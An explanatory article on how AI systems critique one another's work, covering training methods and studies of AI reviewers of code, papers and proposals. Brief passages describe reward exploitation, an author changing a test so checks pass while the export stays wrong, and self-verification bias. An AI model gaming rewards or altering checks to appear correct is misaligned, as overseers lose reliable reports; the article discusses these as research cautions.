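# How AI systems critique each other's work, and how the feedback changes what they produce next

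## What is a critique loop between AI systems?

In a critique loop, one AI system produces a piece of work, an AI system reviews it in words, and the review changes what the first system produces next. The work may be a computer program, a summary, a proof or an essay. Most of the systems in these loops are large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many run as agents, which also take actions such as editing files and running tests. Critique loops are appealing because a model's first attempt is often not its best, and models now write far more than people have time to check.

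The *author* is the system whose work is under review; research papers also call it the actor, the generator or the policy. The *critic* reviews the work and writes a *critique*, which is all of its written feedback on one output. A critique contains comments, questions or both, and a comment or question attached to a particular place in the work is an *annotation*. A *judge* only scores an output or picks the better of two, with or without reasons. The same model can fill several of these roles. In *self-critique*, the author reviews its own work. In *cross-model critique*, a different model reviews it, usually one from another developer.

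The author receives a task $x$ and writes a first output $y_0$. The critic reads $x$ and $y_0$ and writes a critique $c$. The author then reads all three and writes a *revision*, $y_1$. *Uptake* is the degree to which $y_1$ does what $c$ asked. High uptake is good only when $c$ is right. The cycle can repeat to give $y_2$, $y_3$ and so on, so it needs a stopping rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) separates loops that stop when the output seems good enough from loops that stop when an external check, such as a test suite, passes. According to the paper, most deployed systems of the first kind use one or two rounds of critique. The paper also notes that feedback can come from the author itself, another model or a tool, and that a tool's result does not depend on any model's opinion.

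Judging an answer, critiquing it and revising it call for different skills. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on each as a separate task. One of their examples uses a story about a quiet, hard-working king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. An answer summarising the setting places the story in a medieval kingdom. In the judging task, the model says only whether the answer has a flaw, which it does. In the critique task, it explains that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and in the revision task it adds Minecraft. The researchers also trained models to rewrite answers without a critique. This comparison matters because a second attempt may beat the first even without useful feedback. Models could often tell that an answer was bad without being able to say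 why, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew.

That work, one of the origins of the field, showed that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. In the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained on the rewrites. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar cycle using only prompts, with no training, while *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) saved an agent's written reflections for its next attempt. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) returned to training a dedicated critic, CriticGPT, which attaches comments to quoted passages of code.

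### How long the feedback lasts

These early systems differ most in what the critique changes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies the whole field by this difference and by when the feedback acts, because the same feedback can have quite different effects depending on when the agent uses it. The paper takes the term "verbal reinforcement learning" from Shinn and colleagues and widens it to cover any method in which an agent uses natural-language feedback to improve its behaviour.

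The survey by Tayal and colleagues has three categories. In the first, language defines the task before work begins by setting out the goal, the possible actions and what counts as success. In the second, language guides the work while the model is running, without changing the model itself. In the third, language is used in training. The first category mostly falls outside a critique loop, since there is no output to review yet. The second includes memory, which they treat as a way to extend feedback beyond a single episode. Memory deserves separate treatment when the question is what an author will produce next, because a saved lesson remains available after the draft that prompted it is finished. Tayal and colleagues describe their scheme as an organising lens, not a strict partition.

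Feedback can affect only the present draft, later tasks through stored instructions, or all later output through the model's weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The survey illustrates its categories with a coding agent that resolves an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A more detailed version of that example covers all three effects.

Suppose a user reports that a monthly sales export leaves out the last day of the month. The report and the existing code are the task $x$. The author writes a patch, $y_0$. In a test, the export for March should have 31 rows but has 30. The critic reads the report, the patch and the test log, and comments on one line: "This loop stops before the end date, so 31 March never enters the export. Include the end date." It also asks, "Does the weekly report use the same function, and would it then count Sunday twice?" The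 author corrects the loop, checks the weekly report and submits $y_1$, which passes. If nothing else happens, the critique has no further effect, and the same author may make the same mistake on a similar task in a fresh session.

A lesson reaches the second span only if someone or something writes it down. The author, or another program, adds a line to a file of notes, such as "Date ranges in this project include both ends. Test the first and last day before submitting." Text that the author rereads on each task is called *stored instructions*, a term that covers prompts, memories, playbooks and files that describe a skill. The weights don't change, and a person can read the new line and delete it if it is wrong. But the line helps only when the author loads the file, and Tayal and colleagues warn that poor memories spread mistakes from task to task and that old ones mislead once circumstances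 change.

The third span begins when a developer gathers this episode with many others and trains the author on them. The aim is for the author to get the end date right at the first attempt, in other projects too, without a critic or notes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) makes this the formal goal. The model receives written feedback during training and is then tested on the quality of its first answer without that feedback. After training, an agent can usually still get feedback by running its code, but most human comments are available only during training. A change to weights is also much harder to inspect than a line in a file, and harder to reverse selectively.

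A lasting change over the second or third span is an *update*. A revision on its own is not one, however good it is.

### Scoring a critic's fault-finding

A critic can report faults that do not exist, and it can miss real ones. Researchers therefore measure both *precision*, the share of reported faults that are real, and *recall*, the share of real faults that the critic reported.

Say a patch has four real faults, and a critic writes five comments, three of which each identify a different one. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two:

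$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here F1 is about 0.67. F1 is preferable to an ordinary average because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall when the two are far apart. A critic that objected to every line of a 100-line program with four faulty lines would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.04. The ordinary average would be 0.52, which looks respectable, while F1 would be 0.08.

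Improving one of these two measures tends to worsen the other. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. Which error matters more depends on the use. A missed security hole may do far more harm than ten false alarms, unless the author changes working code in response to all ten.

All of this assumes a reliable list of the faults. If the list is missing a real fault, a critic that finds it scores lower on precision.

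### How feedback becomes training

The simplest way to change a model's weights is to train it on good examples. This training uses $x$ and $y_1$ to adjust the model so that it is more likely to write $y_1$. Most other methods in this field use reinforcement learning, preference pairs or distillation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, explains all of these methods.

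In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries an action, receives a number called a *reward*, and changes to get more reward in future. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that learns when to switch the heating on. For a language model, the usual setup treats an entire response as one action with one reward. The reward may come from a check with a definite result, such as a test suite, or from a *reward model*, which is a model trained to predict human preferences. Both only approximate what the developer wants, and a model trained too hard on either learns to exploit the difference. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

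A raw reward is hard to interpret, because a score of 0.6 might be excellent on one task and poor on another. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, solves this by comparison. The author writes a group of $G$ answers to the same task, each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the method computes the answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

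The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the author writes four patches and one passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful patch gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58.

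As Lambert notes, dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to tasks where nearly all attempts have the same result. If only one of eight patches succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, but if four succeed, each of those gets an advantage of exactly 1. Some researchers skip the division for this reason, although that gives less weight to hard tasks with a single success, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

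In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. GRPO does not use that network. Training described as "critic-free" may therefore still use a model that writes reviews.

*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, needs no reward and no fresh attempts during training. Its data are pairs: for each task, a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$. A critique loop yields such pairs almost for free, with the revision as the chosen output and the first draft as the rejected one, provided that something has confirmed the revision is better. The method first measures how far training has shifted the model towards an output $y$:

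$$s(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The shift $s(y)$ is positive if the output has become likelier since training began and negative if it has become less likely. For each pair, training then lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

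The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen output gains more than the rejected one. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Standard DPO gives every pair equal weight, so a revision that fixes a fatal bug counts the same as one that improves a variable name.

*Distillation* trains a student model to behave like a teacher model. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. But this trains the student on the teacher's text, while in later use it must continue its own, including text that has already gone wrong. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token the student chose. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability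 than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end.

The teacher can be the same model given extra information, such as a critique. Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. A judging model looked through Composer's attempts for common bugs and, where it found one, inserted a short written hint. The hint changed the probabilities Composer assigned to what it had written. Training then moved the probabilities Composer assigned without the hint towards those it assigned with it. Cursor combined this with other training objectives, such as whether the code was correct. In the sales-export case, the hint would be the comment about the end date, and the trained model would be more likely to write the right loop without seeing that comment.

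### What words add to a score

The failed March test shows that the patch is wrong. In its comment, the critic also explains where the patch is wrong and what to change, which a score can't convey. Shinn and colleagues' main argument for verbal feedback is that an agent given only a reward has trouble working out which of its many steps caused the failure.

GRPO has this problem because, in its usual form, it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When $y_0$ fails, training makes hundreds of sound tokens less likely along with the one faulty expression. These errors average out only over many attempts, as the sound tokens also appear in successful answers. If all four patches in a group fail, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that task from the reward. A critic could still write a useful comment on each patch.

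Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much they compress a critique. The least compressed methods train the model on the task, the full critique and the revised output together. Next are methods that use feedback only to choose which outputs enter the training set, followed by methods that reduce it to a number for each step of a solution. The most compressed methods keep only which of two outputs was better. A DPO pair made from the two patches would record that $y_1$ beat $y_0$ but omit any mention of end dates, so the model would have to infer the reason from the difference between the patches.

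Compression has advantages, though. Preferences are cheap to collect in bulk now that models can supply them. The survey also reports that scoring individual steps works substantially better than giving the final answer one score. This suggests to me that critiques are useful partly because they locate the fault, which a score can also do if someone attaches it to the right step.

There is no general theory of when the extra detail in written feedback is worth the resources it requires, and Tayal and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. The support for written feedback comes from experiments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, for example, two methods of training on written feedback produced better first answers on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and writing than strong baselines that used rewards and text feedback.

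Written critiques can also do more damage. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to act on full critiques may learn to act on all of them, including the incorrect ones. If the critic in the sales-export case had said the test was wrong and should expect 30 rows, an author that followed the critique would have changed the test. Every check would then have passed, but the export would still be missing a day.

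## How well can one model find faults in another's work?

The AI critics that researchers tested in 2026 find important faults about as reliably as a good human reviewer, but more of their objections are wrong. Models do much worse at deciding which of two research ideas is better. Both results depend on how researchers establish which faults are real.

### Planted errors and expert ratings

Researchers can plant an error in a piece of work and see whether the critic reports it. In the sales-export example, they would start from a correct loop, change it to stop a day early, and credit any critic that objected to the end date. The test is easy to repeat on each new model, and it measures recall well because the researchers know where every planted error is. Precision is harder to measure, since the work may already have had other faults that aren't on the researchers' list of planted errors.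 Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Someone who breaks a program on purpose usually changes one spot, whereas an author who has misunderstood the task may write code that is wrong throughout.

The alternative is to have an expert judge whether each comment is right. A critic then gets credit for finding a fault that nobody knew about. But expert time is expensive, and experts disagree. This method also can't count the faults that every reviewer missed, so it measures precision better than recall.

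Many studies of AI reviewers have used a weaker test, checking whether the model's overall score or accept-or-reject decision matches the human one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, point out that human decisions are unstable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent roughly 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

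Suppose each committee accepts 26 papers out of 100, and 13 of these are the same. The committees agree on 74 papers. A program that rejected every paper without reading it would also agree with either committee on 74. Two reviews can also reach the same decision for different reasons, and an author revising the paper needs to know those reasons.

### Early critics

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on natural flaws in ordinary summaries and on flaws planted in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Their answers were harder to fault, but on most tasks they were still better than small models at critiquing their own work.

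A study of 2022 models found that they recognise flaws they do not state. A judge and a critic built from the same model can therefore disagree, because the judge may give a low score while the critic lists nothing serious. The author then has no stated flaw to fix, but the low score is a reason to look again. The models of 2022 were far weaker than today's, so the size of the gap between recognising and stating flaws is mainly of historical interest.

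Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used planted errors to train CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in review. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

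CriticGPT's developers could adjust the length of its critiques. The system generated many candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest sum of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage of code the critique commented on. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

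### Expert ratings of 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues applied the expert-rating method to newer models and much harder material. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, including 73 from *Nature Communications*. Each paper's official human reviews and pre-review manuscript were public, so people and models assessed the same draft.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each ran as an agent that could open the paper's supplementary files, figures and code, run commands and search the web, with the publisher's sites blocked. Each could make at most five criticisms per review, and each criticism consisted of a claim, quoted evidence and comments. The models averaged 4.2 criticisms per review, while human reviewers, who had no limit, averaged 8.8.

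Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from both groups. They first checked whether each criticism was correct, for example whether a figure really lacked error bars. If it was correct, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism passed on all counts only if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and came with enough evidence.

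The scientists also picked out the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The results, averaged over papers, were as follows.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed on all counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
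| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant (p = 0.009), although the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 20 percentage points. The other two models did not differ reliably from the top-rated human, and all three beat the lowest-rated one. The models scored well because they raised more important points, even though they were wrong more often than the top-rated human. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was incorrect or unclear, compared with about one in thirteen of the top-rated human's. An author that acted on every comment would therefore make a fair number of pointless or harmful changes.

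The models' limit of five criticisms complicates the comparison. Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the models, but it also meant that the models left out their weaker points, while the human reviews included typos and other small matters. The scientists passed 544 of the top-rated humans' criticisms on all counts and 259 of GPT-5.2's, counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. The top-rated humans thus gave authors about twice as many good criticisms, along with many more lesser ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, and that the other two models did so on just under a third.

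The ratings are also noisy. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, and two raters who each called a random 85% of them correct would agree about 75% of the time. The scientists agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time, and GPT-5.2's lead comes largely from its significance ratings. Averaging thousands of ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement but would not remove any preference the raters shared for the models' detailed style. The models' distinctive format also made their reviews easy to identify.

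### What the models found and what they got wrong

A single model made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human made 25.8% of them. By this measure, a model covers another reviewer's points about as well as a person does. The models commented on the target of 64.2% of a human's criticisms, but often made a different point about it. For example, one reviewer might say that a figure lacks error bars while another dislikes its colours.

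Of the models' criticisms, 26% had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also made, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They gave the top significance rating to 57.6% of the new criticisms and 63.5% of the shared ones.

The models' reviews overlapped far more than the human reviews did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, and counted how many pairs made the same point about the same target. The figure was about 21% for two models and about 3% for two humans. Some of that gap is due to length, because longer reviews score lower even when they share the same proportion of their points. Two four-comment reviews that share two points match on 2 of 16 pairs, or 12.5%, while two eight-comment reviews that share four points match on 4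 of 64, or 6.25%. The human reviews were about twice as long, so adjusting for length would bring the ratio nearer three to one, which still means that a second model adds less than a second person would.

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints from the scientists' written remarks into 16 recurring weaknesses in the models' criticism. The most common, with 54 complaints, was not knowing what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but researchers at CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keep that material internal, and the expert called the comment irrelevant. Another 46 complaints were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

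In 37 cases a model reported that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution study for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a calibration procedure for that purpose and included its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount an agent has to read, because a model summarises files that exceed what it can hold at once and loses details. These errors should be among the easier ones to catch, because they can be confirmed by rechecking the paper. The next most common complaints were about repetition between the models (28) and vague or long-winded reviews (24).

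Most of the scientists' 132 favourable remarks were about laborious checking, such as noticing faulty statistical assumptions and reading the code. When GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, it compared an equation with the algorithm and the submitted code, and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed, and admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long.

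People wrote all 82 papers, and no AI system revised any of them in response to the comments, so the study measures only the critics, not a full AI-to-AI loop. A model's draft may have different faults from a scientist's, and a critic with similar training may miss them. The papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, so some of them, or their public reviews, could also have been in the models' training data.

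### A benchmark built from the ratings

Because it is impractical to spend 469 hours of expert time on each new model, Kim and colleagues used 78 of the papers to build PeerReview Bench, in which a model replaces the scientists as judge. The benchmark measures precision, the share of a critic's comments that the judge passes on every criterion, and recall, the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the critic also makes.

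Later models had middling F1 scores, with 41.4% for GPT-5.4, 48.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 50.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The highest of the twelve scores was 50.9%, for the older Claude Opus 4.5, and the lowest was 22.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's and Google's newer models did worse than their predecessors from the main study, and Anthropic's did about the same.

Low recall accounts for much of this. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of only 26.6%. A person might not score much better, since a human reviewer covers only about a quarter of another's criticisms, though Kim and colleagues describe a substantial gap to the human ceiling. The limit of five comments also reduces recall. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to fifteen, it made 7.4 on average instead of 3.6. Recall rose to 42.3% and F1 to 58.6%, with no loss of precision. CriticGPT had a tradeoff between catching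 more bugs and inventing more, but GPT-5.4 did not show one here, at least with a limit of fifteen comments.

The precision figures need more caution because the judge passed a larger share of comments than the scientists did. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's comments, whereas the scientists had passed 60.0% on nearly the same papers. The figures were 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The judge ranked the three models in the same order as the scientists but exaggerated the differences. Kim and colleagues had checked that model judges agree with scientists about as often as scientists agree with one another, but that check can miss a bias in one direction. The researchers list leniency towards technically detailed comments among the judge's faults, so a developer who trained a critic on this score might get one that is good at sounding technical.

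### AI reviews at a large conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AI reviewing in use. AAAI-26, an AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Producing them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper.

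The system examined each paper in five stages, which covered its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. To test this design, Biswas and colleagues planted flaws of all five kinds in published papers. The full system caught substantially more of them than a model that was simply asked for a review, so a critic's performance depends on the procedure as well as the model.

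The conference also surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them, and got 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). The AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The scientists who rated the *Nature*-family reviews also found the AI's scrutiny useful but less accurate.

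Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review changed their view of the paper.

These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and authors were more favourable than reviewers. An author may find a review thorough without checking every claim in it, so the survey is much weaker evidence of accuracy than ratings of individual criticisms. Respondents also complained that the reviews were too long and did not separate serious problems from small ones. The models in the *Nature*-family study, which were limited to five criticisms, scored well on significance, so limiting the number of comments may be a simple way to make a critic choose the most important ones.

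### Judging whether an idea is good

Some reviews have to decide whether a piece of work is worth doing at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so the models were assessing a model's work, but as judges choosing between two proposals rather than as critics commenting on one.

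Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Some had misread a proposal, but more often they disagreed about which techniques would work or how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility. Agreement reached 68% for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The benchmark uses only these judgments, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. This leaves 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label 77% of the time.

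The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%. The others scored as low as about 41%, all within the range of chance. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points either way, so the order of the models means little. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here, so strength on those tests does not guarantee good judgment of proposals.

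Part of the gap comes from the models focusing on how well each proposal answered its research question, although the instructions told both people and models not to. Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to these questions. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about 4 correct choices among the 18 pairs that answered the same one. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

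One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals before discussing them, and the models had no discussion at all. The labels also record a small group's preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

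Still, there are good reasons to expect models to differ in how well they find errors and how well they judge worth. The evidence for an error is usually in the work itself. A critic can point to the loop that stops a day early, and anyone who doubts it can run the March export. One counterexample is enough to establish the error. To judge a proposal, a model has to predict the results of carrying it out, compare them with other uses of the same time, and know what the field already takes for granted. Two competent people can agree on every fact in a proposal and still rank it differently. The complaints about the *Nature*-family reviews fit this division, since the models did best at checking code and statistics and worst at knowing what a specialist would let pass. However, the same models were good at choosing which faults in a finished paper mattered, so the division isn't absolute.

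A model's verdict on an idea can also depend heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound machine-learning proposals from unsound ones. On expert-labelled proposals, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal under an ordinary prompt but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones.

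## Who should the critics be, and how should they be arranged?

The simplest arrangement is for a model to critique its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models tended to give worse answers after rechecking their own reasoning without outside information. According to Song's *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), a later survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues traced the problem to the feedback step. The models could not reliably find their errors, so they had little information to guide their revisions.

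A check that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does harm whenever most answers start out right. Suppose an author gets 80 of 100 problems right, then changes 10 of its answers at random. On average, it will spoil 8 right answers and repair at most 2 wrong ones.

Models have since become much better at finding faults, and they seldom work without outside information. A coding agent, for example, can run the March export and count the rows. The 2023 result now matters most for work that nobody can check by running it or looking up facts.

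A self-critic in the same conversation shares the author's weights and has also read the reasoning behind the draft. A fresh session of the same model sees the draft without that reasoning. A model from another developer, also in a fresh session, has different weights too. Models can be more lenient towards work that the conversation presents as their own, which is another reason to expect a fresh session to help.

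### Testing a second model

Song compared all three kinds of reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. The 150 errors included wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song ran ten kinds of review, 90 sessions each, and a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords.

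| Reviewer | Material | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
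| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and original request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and original request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | Whole conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session raised Claude's F1 by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. When the fresh session also received the original request, it did worse than the same-session review. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but not significantly higher than Claude in a fresh session. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The precision figures are underestimates, as they usually are with planted errors.

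Using a second model helped most clearly when reviews were combined. One fresh-session Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference (adjusted p = 0.006). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

A little algebra separates two possible reasons for the gain. The *Jaccard overlap* $J$ of two reviews is the number of errors that both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of their 85 errors, so $J$ is 0.41. Suppose two critics each have recall $r$ and together cover a share $U$ of the errors. Adding their separate recalls counts the shared errors, $JU$, twice. So $2r = U + JU$, which gives

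$$U = \frac{2r}{1+J}$$

The average recall of the two reviews in the mixed pair was 0.40. At that recall, the formula gives a combined coverage of 57% with $J$ at 0.41, and 53% with $J$ at 0.52, the average overlap between two fresh-session Claude reviews. If the critics' misses were independent, they would cover 64%. The lower overlap therefore accounts for about 4 points of the measured 14-point gap.

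Most of the rest comes from recall. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, while the GPT-5.4 run in the mixed pair found 64, so the second reviewer was better as well as different. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews together found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Song says that the experiment does not separate the effect of independence from the effect of capability.

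The data have other weaknesses. Song worked alone and reused the test material and the Claude reviews from earlier preprints. While auditing the records, Song dropped 14 failed calls. Song also dropped one run of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The other Claude records contain no raw output to check against. In the main fresh-session run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the error descriptions were in Korean, so the keyword matcher may have undercounted the errors Claude found. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from an older error-detection benchmark, the mixed pair did no better than two reviews by the same model.

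The best reviewer also seemed to depend on the kind of work, though there were only ten pieces of each kind. On code, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7% and GPT-5.4 had 37.2%. On tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions, with GPT-5.4 reaching 42.1% and fresh-session Claude 24.5%. Outside models also make mistakes about the author's tools. A keyword search classed 9.4% of their false alarms as gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, mostly claims that some feature or tool did not exist.

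### Errors that models share

Models from different developers still make correlated errors. Song cites work by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers also repeated one another's points far more than human reviewers did.

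Correlation is stronger still when a model reviews itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models, which answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, including its own. Every judgment used a fresh session that did not reveal which model had written the answer.

All six models accepted their own errors more readily than the others' errors. After the researchers allowed for some models accepting more answers in general and some writing more convincing mistakes, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it had written the answer itself. For example, a model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 93% at 8.53.

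Since the reviewing model did not know whose answer it was judging, loyalty to its own work can't explain much of this. A likelier explanation is that it misread the image in the same way twice. When Jin, Zhao and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but it can't remove a weakness in the model itself. (Judges that prefer their own model family's output raise a related problem.)

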